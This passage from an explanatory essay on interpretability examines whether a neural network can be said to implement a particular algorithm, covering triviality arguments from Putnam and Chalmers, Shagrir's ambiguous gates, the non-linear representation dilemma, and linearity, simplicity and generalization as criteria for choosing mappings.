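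Inputs make such a mapping harder to construct, but it is still possible if the system has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a complete recording would. We label each of these states with the state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Suppose one machine always outputs zero, and another checks whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add an input memory and a dial to the first machine, it also implements the second, even though it never does any arithmetic and the recording has no effect on its output.

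Chalmers concluded that simple automata were the wrong format for describing minds, and proposed using automata whose state is a list of substates. Each substate must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the rules must hold for every combination of substates. Most input memories fail this test because, if each region keeps its own record of the inputs, it changes independently of the other regions, while under the rules its next substate usually depends on theirs.

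An object could still qualify trivially if every part copied the records of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers thought that no realistic object could do this, and that Searle's wall almost certainly lacks the causal organization to run WordStar. But it troubled him that such an object was logically possible, and he left open the problem of finding a condition that would exclude it.

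### A gate that is both AND and OR

Ruling out rocks and walls doesn't guarantee that each object runs only one program. Shagrir accepts most of this reply to Putnam, but he describes an electrical gate that meets all the conditions and still implements two different logical operations. The gate has two inputs. Its output is 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are at least 5 volts, 0 to 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and 2.5 to 5 volts otherwise. If we call the three ranges low (below 2.5), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 or more), the order of the inputs doesn't matter and there are six cases:

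| inputs | output | split at 5 volts | split at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if 5 volts or more counts as 1, and OR if 2.5 volts or more counts as 1. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, including ones the gate never receives. Neither needs Putnam's odd groupings, because each splits the voltages at a single point.

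Larger circuits can have the same ambiguity. A description must split the voltages at the same point throughout the circuit, so a row of four such gates is either four ANDs or four ORs. But Shagrir describes another gate that computes AND under both descriptions, because its output is in the lower of its two inputs' ranges. A row that alternates the two kinds of gate is either AND-AND-AND-AND or AND-OR-AND-OR.

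Not every pair of operations can share a gate in this way. No gate can compute XOR when split at 5 volts and NAND ("not both") when split at 2.5, although Shagrir offers a third gate as an example of this. When one input is in the middle range and the other is high, XOR requires an output of at least 5 volts and NAND requires one below 2.5. Four voltage ranges would be enough for any pair, since each range could stand for one digit in each computation, but such a gate looks more like two circuits sharing a wire.

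Matthias Scheutz proposed taking the grouping of physical states from an established physical theory and asking which automaton captures all of the object's causal structure under that grouping. For the AND/OR gate, that automaton computes an operation on three values. Shagrir agrees, but replies that anything implementing the three-valued operation also implements AND and OR. Both are correct simplifications of it, just as "count" and "or" both fitted the first XOR network, although here neither is a coarser version of the other.

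Something outside the gate might favor one description. If the output drives a lamp that lights at 5 volts, it is natural to say that the gate computes AND. Shagrir replies that the outside device can be ambiguous too. A lamp that glowed dimly from 2.5 volts and brightly from 5 would leave us with the same choice. The people who build a neural network usually decide in advance what its inputs and outputs stand for, which leaves less room for this ambiguity there, but they assign no such meanings to the hidden layers.

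### A recoding that does the computing

The units of a neural network seem to be the separate parts that Chalmers requires, but each variable in an alignment map can depend on the whole layer. Chalmers warned that if arbitrary mappings of the whole system can determine each variable, his requirement no longer excludes anything.

Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted alignment maps, and they describe a small circuit that shows what a generous class lets in. The circuit solves the two-pairs task from the previous section (yes if both pairs match or neither does). Its hidden layer holds two values:

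- d1 is 1 if the left pair is the same and 0 if it is different
- d2 is 1 if the final answer is yes and 0 if it is no

The output copies d2, and d1 has no effect. The usual algorithm also needs the result for the right pair, which no part of this hidden layer holds. But we can work it out from d1 and d2, because the items in the right pair match exactly when d1 equals d2. So we can recode the layer as b1 = d1, with b2 = 1 if d1 equals d2 and b2 = 0 otherwise.

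Suppose that in the base input the items in the left pair differ and those in the right pair match, so d1 and d2 are both 0. In the source input, the items in the left pair match. If we copy only d1 from the source, the output is still no, although the algorithm predicts yes. In the new variables b1 and b2, the base is (0, 1), and copying b1 from the source gives (1, 1). Converting this back gives d1 = 1 and d2 = 1, and the output is yes. The recoded circuit passes every test of this kind. But the algorithm requires a comparison of the two results, and nothing after the circuit's hidden layer makes one. The comparison happens in the conversion from b1 and b2 back to d1 and d2. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm.

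### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a free enough map can do the same for whole algorithms. They allow any invertible recoding of each hidden layer, keep the meaning of the inputs and outputs fixed, and test the result with interchange interventions. Their Theorem 1 has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
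2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations. Mathematicians call this injectivity.
3. From every layer, the rest of the network can produce each possible output if someone sets that layer's activations suitably. This is a form of surjectivity.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's steps its own place in the right order, with at least one unit per layer left over.
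5. The network gives the right answer for every input when nobody intervenes.

Given these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a recoding under which every interchange intervention on the network gives the result the algorithm predicts.

A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden units, and the pair of activations is different for each of the four inputs. (The two XOR networks from the first section don't qualify, because each gives two of its inputs the same activations.) We can number the inputs 1 for neither, 2 for A alone, 3 for B alone and 4 for both, and recode the hidden layer so that input 1 has the coordinates (1, 1), input 2 has (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate stands for a step of the algorithm, and the second is left over. If the step is "A and not B", it is true when the first coordinate is 2, and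 if the step is "A and B", it is true when that coordinate is 4.

Replacing the first coordinate for "neither" with its value for "A alone" gives (2, 1). No input produces this pair, so we can still choose which activations it converts back to. We can tell from the coordinates that the step comes from input 2 and everything else from input 1, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. We then pick activations from which the network gives that answer. They exist by assumption 3, and there are infinitely many because a small enough change in them doesn't alter the answer. Each mixed pair can therefore have its own activations, so the recoding is still invertible.

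Two algorithms for XOR make opposite predictions for these three interventions:

| base | source | mixed coordinates | "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", with "A and not B" from the source | "(A or B) and not (A and B)", with "A and B" from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | A alone | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | B alone | (3, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| both | neither | (1, 4) | 0 | 1 |

Without changing the network's weights, we can match the first algorithm by converting (2, 1) into activations that lead to an output of 1, or the second by converting it into activations that lead to 0.

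The full proof repeats this layer by layer for any number of inputs and steps. Each new coordinate alone identifies the input, which is possible because there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. The leftover coordinate records everything that happened in earlier layers, including interventions.

The argument depends mostly on different inputs having different activations. If two inputs had the same activations, no recoding could distinguish them, so the network couldn't match an algorithm that needs to. This is why the hand-built network in the previous section can't be running the algorithm that compares x1 with x3, however free the map is. When all the activations are distinct, every layer is in effect one of Chalmers's input memories. Like the parts of his ever-growing object, each new coordinate records everything, but it doesn't have to grow because a real number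 has unlimited digits.

The theorem also has the consequence Putnam drew for functionalism. If two networks solve the same task and satisfy the other assumptions, then both implement any algorithm for the task that fits into both of them. Saying which of these algorithms a network runs would tell us nothing about the network beyond its outputs.

### Do real networks meet the assumptions?

The first assumption is safe for most applications. There are countably many texts, and only finitely many images of a given size.

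The second looks less safe, because ReLU can erase the differences between negative numbers. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct in every layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended this to trained models and to the activations at the last position alone. They argue that two prompts share these activations only if the weights fall in a set that random initialization has zero probability of hitting and that gradient descent doesn't move into. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

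Nikolaou and colleagues also made about 5 billion comparisons between prompts and found no collisions in any layer of the models they tested. Storing the weights at lower precision didn't create any. From the activations of GPT-2 Small at every position, they recovered all 100 of their test prompts exactly. They see this as a sound basis for interpretability, since missing information can't explain a probe's failure. But the triviality objection also relies mainly on different prompts having different activations. This holds for random weights too, so distinct activations are no evidence that a network does anything useful with its input.

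Both results have limits on an actual computer. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, which is fewer than the number of 4,000-token prompts from a vocabulary of 128,000, so some long prompts must share their last-position activations. This doesn't affect the theorem much, because it uses the activations at every position. The proof's requirement that each new coordinate identify the whole input is a bigger problem, because a 64-bit number can't do this even for all four-token prompts from that vocabulary. Recording everything in every part required a large object in Chalmers's case, and here it requires very precise numbers.

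The third assumption can fail because some language models can't produce certain tokens from any activations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice, and it hardly matters for tasks with yes-or-no answers. More importantly, the assumption concerns what the network could do with any possible activations. The proof converts every mixed state back to activations that the network reaches only through an intervention on that layer. Someone who accepts only interventions that keep the network in its natural states would therefore reject the proof's map, but not necessarily every other map that fits.

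"Any algorithm" also means any algorithm that fits into the network. An algorithm with 100 steps that each depend on the one before needs a network with at least 100 layers, so the theorem doesn't show that a three-layer network implements it. Many rival algorithms still qualify, because an algorithm with a single intermediate step fits into almost any network.

### Experiments with flexible maps

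The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiments with three kinds of map: one that uses the units as they are, linear recodings such as rotations, and a small invertible neural network of adjustable size.

The network for the two-pairs task had three hidden layers of 16 units. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to locate earlier in the network. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% even when the network had random weights.

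The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to name the recipient in sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the milk. The algorithm has one intermediate step, which finds the name that is repeated as the giver, and it then returns the other name. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA for untrained models of every size, and they also aligned the two trained models that couldn't do the task with the algorithm, although less accurately. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, while the largest map had near-perfect IIA from the beginning. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

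### How an untrained network can pass

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it can't explain the results for untrained networks. This assumption is necessary because, without an intervention, recoding a layer and converting it back leaves the network's output unchanged. An algorithm that solves the task therefore can't be an abstraction of a network that doesn't, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

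IIA, however, counts only runs with an intervention. The base and source are nearly always different inputs, so the map can usually convert the mixed state into activations that lead to the right answer. DAS trains the map on the algorithm's answers, so the map can learn to do the task itself. The network then only has to turn those activations into one of two answers, which random weights may do well enough. Even the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's ordinary accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that this map may have learned the task too.

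Checking a network's ordinary answers would expose these cases, but it wouldn't help in a further experiment, where every network solved the task almost perfectly. This task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair and at least one other pair match. One algorithm checks "left and middle" and "middle and right", and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks "middle" and "left or right", and answers yes if both succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to run the first algorithm in their second layer, and others to run the second algorithm there.

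With linear maps, IIA in that layer was essentially perfect for the algorithm a network was trained to run, and about 75% or 65% for the rival, depending on the network. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished. These are probably the most worrying results in the paper, because we know which algorithm each network was trained to run, and IIA with non-linear maps no longer distinguishes it from the rival.

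### What a map can learn

Even the non-linear maps failed for one algorithm, which solves the two-pairs task by storing the first object itself as its intermediate step. In the trained network, its IIA stayed at around 50%, about the same as guessing. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had lost the information. They compared the activations for 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activations.

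The map probably failed because it was too small. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% accuracy on them, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on its training data. Training the network had also pushed the representations of inputs with the same two comparison results very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance found between two such inputs was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose comparison results differed. The first object's identity can still be recovered in principle, but only by a map that picks up tiny differences.

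Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They warn that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the test sentences used entirely different names, the researchers could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

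This is encouraging, but it doesn't tell us which maps to allow. Linear maps may miss steps that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can fit algorithms the network doesn't run. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They thought their results favored linear maps, since IIA with these maps followed the model's actual performance more closely, but they couldn't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

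## Whether linearity, simplicity or generalization picks out the right mapping

The usual argument for allowing only linear maps is that a layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can immediately use any value that a weighted sum can recover. It would need further computation to extract a value encoded in, for example, the fourth decimal place of an activation.

### Linearity

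This argument supports the linear representation hypothesis, which Sutter and colleagues define as the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. If the hypothesis is true, a researcher who allows only linear maps is relying on a fact about networks, not just a convention.

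*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives one reason to expect networks to be linearly alike. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve the same hard task are more likely to resemble each other. For networks that use ReLU or softplus (a smoothed version of ReLU), the paper proves that a linear map connects minimal solutions to the same hard task. However, trained networks are often far from minimal. The theorems also compare networks with each other, not with an algorithm, so two networks could be linear recodings of each other and still both store some variable non-linearly.

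Some small networks do store variables that way. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment by Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks learned what the researchers called "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction stores the symbol and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position in the sequence.

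A simplified version has two symbols, three positions and two coordinates. Each A adds to the first coordinate and each B adds to the second. The amount is 1 for the first position, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, so ABA becomes (1.01, 0.1). These are all eight sequences, in order of their first coordinate:

| sequence | first coordinate | second coordinate | second symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
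| BBB | 0 | 1.11 | B |
| BBA | 0.01 | 1.1 | B |
| BAB | 0.1 | 1.01 | A |
| BAA | 0.11 | 1 | A |
| ABB | 1 | 0.11 | B |
| ABA | 1.01 | 0.1 | B |
| AAB | 1.1 | 0.01 | A |
| AAA | 1.11 | 0 | A |

The first symbol is easy to read, since it is A whenever the first coordinate is above 0.5. But no weighted sum with a cutoff gives the second symbol, because it changes from B to A, back to B, then to A again as the first coordinate rises. To find it, we have to read the first symbol, subtract its contribution and look at the remainder. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network had lost the second symbol.

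A representation can also look non-linear because researchers are looking for the wrong variable. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT model on games of Othello, looked for black and white pieces, and concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by looking for pieces that belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's color is the XOR of whose turn it is and whether the piece belongs to that player, so no weighted sum of the two gives the color, even if the network stores both linearly. This result supports the linear hypothesis but also makes it harder to refute, because its defenders can always look for a better variable.

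Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is represented non-linearly. But they cite Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found features in such models that need more than one dimension. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The circle spans a plane, so no single direction represents the day, but a linear map can still assign the whole plane to that variable. An interchange intervention on the plane would then replace Monday with Thursday.

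Features like this make it harder to change a value gradually. The straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the circle, and its midpoint is only about 0.22 from the center, where the model represents no day. The slides *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026) summarize experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues on this kind of steering. Moving activations along the curved surface that the model uses shifted its outputs smoothly through neighboring values of a concept, while moving them in a straight line made the outputs jump between values that are not neighbors.

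Requiring linearity also leaves several candidate mappings. In the pet network, the number of dogs and the number of cats are linear in the activations, but so are their sum and difference.

### Natural properties

Sun and Toneva remark that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) similarly considers the view that a neural network is already an algorithm, with each arithmetic operation as a step, but finds that this conflicts with the ordinary notion of an algorithm as a succinct description of programs. Accuracy alone can't rule out such explanations, so many researchers also want explanations to be simple.

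David Lewis's natural properties, used earlier to argue against quaddition, offer an objective kind of simplicity. A few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. The more complicated it is to define another property in terms of these, the less natural it is. In the 1980s, Lewis used this idea against another of Putnam's arguments, that almost any theory is true under some interpretation of its words. He replied that, other things being equal, an interpretation is better if the properties it assigns to the words are more natural.

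If we treat a network's activations as the basic properties, "h1 + h2" has a short definition. Putnam's "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" gets longer with every minute the rock runs its program, and the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof needs a separate clause for each combination of inputs. Lewis's theory would therefore reject these mappings because their definitions are so long, which is also why most people find them silly. If Lewis was right, the ranking of properties is a fact about the world rather than a human choice.

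Ranking properties by naturalness is hard to apply to a network. Physics supplies the perfectly natural properties, and defining even one activation in terms of the charges on a chip takes an enormous definition. If we start from the activations instead, we have assumed that they are the right starting point. That choice affects which quantities have simple definitions. If we start with the numbers of dogs and cats, we have to define the total as their sum, but if we start with the total and the difference (dogs minus cats), we have to define the number of dogs as half the sum of those two. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives a reason to start with the units, but the residual stream has no such step.

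Geiger and colleagues add that interventionism provides no basis for preferring natural mappings. An experimenter can control the network just as well with an ugly mapping as with a natural one, so any objection to ugly mappings must rest on something other than interventionism.

### Description length

Statisticians measure simplicity by the number of bits it takes to write something down. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the standard two-part formula for the minimum description length of data x:

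L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log P(x | H)]

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down a candidate explanation H, and −log₂ P(x | H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data x once H is known. A longer explanation is worth having if it saves more bits in writing down the data than it adds to L(H).

For interpretability, x can be the results of experiments on a network, and H an algorithm together with its alignment map. Suppose a 50-bit explanation correctly predicts 970 out of 1,000 yes-or-no results. If it gives each prediction a probability of 97%, each correct result costs about 0.044 bits and each wrong one about 5.06, which comes to 194 bits for the data and 244 in total. There are then two ways to write the 30 exceptions into the algorithm:

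| explanation | bits for the explanation | bits for the data | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple algorithm, with 30 errors | 50 | 194 | 244 |
| same algorithm plus a list of the 30 exceptions | 50 + 191 | 0 | 241 |
| same algorithm plus a 20-bit rule that covers all 30 | 50 + 20 | 0 | 70 |

The first two are nearly equal in length, and the few extra bits for stating the 97% or the number of exceptions could make either one shorter. The third is far shorter than both. This partly answers the earlier worry that an algorithm with the exceptions written in always fits better than a simple one. The exceptions clearly belong in the algorithm if they follow a pattern, but listing them one by one gains almost nothing.

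The formula also handles the triviality theorem fairly well if we count the length of the map. A map that has to specify the right result for every combination of inputs is about as long as a table of the results, so it compresses nothing.

Researchers who prefer the shortest description still have to decide what it should describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders optimize for short descriptions of a network's activations, while its own method optimizes for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, and the paper calls the length of the parameter description a proxy for that. A description that is shortest for the activations, the parameters or the computation may not be shortest for the other two.

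Using simplicity to choose a mapping also requires deciding how short an algorithm must be. *Mathematical Informatics* defines an algorithm A of a program P as succinct if size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f sets the required compression. For any demanding choice of f, some programs will have no succinct algorithm. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so almost none of those programs can have a description that short. Trained networks are not random programs, but nothing guarantees that each one has a short algorithm.

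### The dispute about probes

Researchers had already argued about simplicity when probes were the main tool, and they never agreed on an answer. A powerful probe can learn the task by itself instead of showing what the network has encoded. According to Sutter and colleagues, some researchers responded by controlling for how much a probe could memorize, some by measuring the trade-off between its complexity and accuracy, and others by using description length.

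Simple probes can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes linear probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer. But when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random ones. The probes were probably picking up information that was already in the words. A simple map is less likely to compute the variable itself, but its success doesn't show that training put the variable in the network.

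### Two identical pathways

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network for which no reasonable measure of simplicity is enough on its own to pick out the right mapping. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B", so it always equals X.

Suppose we explain the output by naming the units that produce it, and we test an explanation by setting all the other units to 0. "A alone" passes because A still carries X to the output, and "B alone" passes for the same reason. "Both" also passes, but a preference for the smallest explanation rules it out and leaves the other two tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two units alike, including Lewis's naturalness and description length, must rank "A alone" and "B alone" equally.

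A different experiment resolves the tie. With X at 0, we set one unit to 1 and compare the output with each explanation's prediction:

| | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| actual output | 1 | 1 |
| "A alone" predicts | 1 | 0 |
| "B alone" predicts | 0 | 1 |
| "both" predicts | 1 | 1 |

Only "both" is right each time. Choosing by simplicity had ruled it out before the deciding experiment, which in this case was worse than failing to choose. The result also makes sense because the network's two units are interchangeable, so a single correct explanation has to treat them alike.

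Adding experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, a backup pathway may work only in certain contexts, and researchers may not know which experiment would reveal it. More interchange interventions of the usual kind also would not rule out the map in the triviality theorem, because that map already passes all of them.

### What a free mapping leaves unexplained

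Geiger and colleagues accept completely free mappings as a basis for implementation, because an experimenter can use any invertible recoding to work out how to produce every change the algorithm describes. But they hold that an algorithm can be implemented by a network without being a good explanation of that network. Researchers see only a sample of what a system does, and they want to predict its behavior on new inputs and after further training. They also tend to have only a vague idea of what a task includes.

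Their example uses two circuits for the two-pairs task. M runs the usual algorithm, which compares each pair separately. M* is the recoded circuit from the previous section. It stores only whether the left pair is the same (d1) and the final answer (d2), but it still implements M if any mapping is allowed.

M and M* differ under intervention. To make M treat the left pair as the same, an experimenter fixes one value at 1. To get the equivalent effect in M*, the experimenter must fix d1 at 1 and also replace the rule for d2, so that d2 encodes only whether the right pair matches. Replacing a rule is closer to rewiring the circuit than to changing a value in it.

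M and M* also lead to different predictions about new objects. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes on the left and faces on the right, and an experimenter replaces the faces with arrows that point up or down. If the child uses M, they only need to learn to compare the arrows, which can appear in four combinations, and the rest works as before. If the child uses M* and has learned d2 as one large table, they have to learn each of the four arrow combinations with each of the four shape combinations, which makes 16 cases. A child who uses M* still "implements M" on the free-mapping definition, but that description would lead us to expect a skill the child doesn't have.

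Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a theorem that helps explain what is odd about M*. Their representation is already divided into blocks of coordinates, with one concept per block. Recoding within a block is harmless, and so is reordering the coordinates if we track where each block went. Any other recoding breaks at least one abstraction built on those blocks. In their example, the recoding replaces x1 with "x1 XOR x2" and leaves x2 unchanged. The intervention "set x1 to 0" then becomes "copy the second coordinate into the first", which no longer sets anything to a fixed value.

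Allowing only recodings that keep interventions simple in the original coordinates would rule out too much, because rotations usually mix coordinates too, and Geiger and colleagues needed a rotation to find the two-pairs algorithm in a trained network. The theorem shows how much freedom is harmless once the blocks are known. Some statistical methods can recover blocks from data, but only under assumptions about how the data were generated.

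### Predicting answers to new prompts

Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment that tests whether the variables found by causal methods help predict a model's behavior on new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used DAS to locate an algorithm's variables in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using familiar prompts from five tasks. They then altered the prompts in ways that should not change the task but made the model less accurate, and tried to predict from those variables which of its answers would be right.

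Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still uses the same variable. In the task with Mary and John, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the model answers a new sentence with the first name. The researchers copy the variable's value from that sentence into several familiar ones. If the model then answers each of those with its first name too, the researchers predict that the answer to the new sentence is correct.

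They compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores are the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are half of the ten altered settings, with the best of several confidence measures in each:

| task | change to the prompts | model's accuracy | counterfactual simulation | confidence | probe |
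|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a price within a range? | new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Mary and John | names from another language | 98% → 83% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| recalling facts | different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| multiple-choice exam | added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| following instructions | longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

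Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The advantage was largest on tasks with a clear algorithm. On the multiple-choice exam in its usual format, confidence scored slightly higher (0.81 against 0.79), probably because questions about law and algebra have little in common besides their layout.

This is good evidence that the DAS variables are more than a fit to the prompts used to find them. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because Huang and colleagues used no other kind. They also found variables in early layers that had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. If two locations for a variable have a similar IIA, they would prefer the one that predicts correctness better, which makes generalization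 a practical way to choose between mappings.

### An explanation that credits the wrong input

How well an explanation generalizes depends on which inputs are allowed. Suppose two sensors on the same door feed a small network that controls an alarm:

- h1 = x1 and h2 = x2
- alarm = h1

The first sensor sets off the alarm, and the second does nothing. But both sensors are on the same door, so the only inputs that ever occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose someone proposes that the second sensor determines h1, and h1 determines the alarm. This explanation gives the right value of h1 for both inputs. It also correctly predicts that the alarm goes off if an experimenter sets h1 to 1 while the door is closed, and stops if the experimenter sets h1 to 0 while the door is open. The explanation is therefore a valid causal abstraction on these inputs, even though the second sensor has no effect on the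 alarm.

Neither linearity nor simplicity rules out the false explanation. The mapping uses the network's own units without recoding them, so it is as linear as a mapping can be. The true explanation is exactly as long as the false one, with "first" in place of "second". A new input does distinguish the two explanations. If the first sensor breaks while the door is open, the input is (0, 1), and the false explanation predicts an alarm, but none sounds.

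We could keep the explanation and add the condition "as long as the sensors agree". Its predictions would then hold, and conditions like this are often reasonable, since many networks rely on regularities that an adversary could break. But the explanation would still be wrong about what causes the alarm. In this network, we can see this without a new input, because the weight from x2 to h1 is zero. We could require every causal link in an explanation to follow a real connection in the network, but this would exclude very little in a large network, where almost everything connects to almost everything else.

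More testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For any explanation and any list of tested inputs, someone could build a network that fits the explanation on every input in the list but not on the next one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that experiments on a set of prompts support claims about an intervention's effect on those prompts, such as an average change in the model's output. It also argues that claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt, under an intervention nobody performed, remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

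The network determines whether an explanation correctly predicts its output on (0, 1), but whether that input matters depends on our interests. A homeowner should care about it because a broken sensor could make x1 and x2 differ. If x1 and x2 were instead two names for one wire, the input could never occur. Geiger and colleagues accept this dependence on interests, and expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

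A theory of the domain, such as linguistics, could help decide which predictions matter. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only maps that respect known linguistic rules, though they report no results. One such rule changes an "n" to an "ng" sound before a "g". If a feature encodes this rule, switching the feature off should make the model produce the form with a plain "n". Restricting the maps this way would make claims about language models easier to refute, but it would miss any rule a model follows that no linguist has described.

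### Later learning

Further training can distinguish between descriptions that agree on every input. In the pet network, the weights are 2 for dogs and 1 for cats, so a photograph with three dogs and one cat gives 7 dollars. If the correct answer is 8, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes each weight by 0.1 times the error times the activation, so the weights become 2.3 and 1.1.

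If training acted on the total and the difference, we would expect their weights to go from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.9 and 0.7, which is equivalent to weights of 2.6 for dogs and 1.2 for cats. Both changes are twice the real ones, so halving the step size makes the prediction exactly right. Gradient descent therefore gives no reason to prefer one description to the other. But if we describe the layer by the number of dogs and ten times the number of cats, we would expect the weight for cats to jump from 1 to 11 while the weight for dogs rises to 2.3. No step size makes both weights right, even though this description gives the right output for every photograph.

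The result changes if the engineer trains with Adam, because Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of the activation. With a step of 0.1, the real weights become 2.1 for dogs and 1.1 for cats. Under the total-and-difference description, the expected weights are 1.6 for the total and 0.6 for the difference, which is equivalent to 2.2 for dogs and 1 for cats. No step size makes these match the real weights. Adam thus favors the dogs-and-cats description, whereas gradient descent favored neither. How the network will learn is as much a fact as its outputs are, but it depends on the training method as well as the network, and an engineer can switch methods without changing any weights.

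## Whether training history, use or charity fixes what a feature is about

Researchers could agree on which algorithm a network runs and which activations carry out each step, and still disagree about what those activations represent. In the house with two door sensors, the unit h2 did the same arithmetic whether it represented doors, signals or draughts. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale because they learn mostly from text, and a sentence is connected to its words, the things it describes and the people who wrote it.

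### A rabbit feature with four possible contents

Suppose a language model has a feature that is active on text about rabbits. Researchers know everything about its place in the algorithm, including what activates it and how much it raises the probability of words such as "rabbit", "hutch" and "burrow". Its activation could still mean any of these:

- the word: "rabbit" appears in the text
- the animal: the text describes a rabbit
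- the next word: "rabbit" is likely to come next
- what people say: people would call the thing in the text a rabbit

All four are true of "We've lost our pet rabbit. Has anyone seen our". But suppose the feature is also active at the end of each of these texts:

| text | the word | the animal | the next word | what people say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Something with long ears hopped out of its burrow and ate our lettuce" (it was a rabbit) | error | correct | error | correct |
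| "Welsh rabbit is melted cheese on toast" | correct | error | error | error |
| "The magician reached into his hat and pulled out a" (it was a scarf) | error | error | correct | error |
| "That big long-eared thing was in the sagebrush again" (it was a jackrabbit) | error | error | error | correct |

Jackrabbits are hares, but many people call them rabbits.

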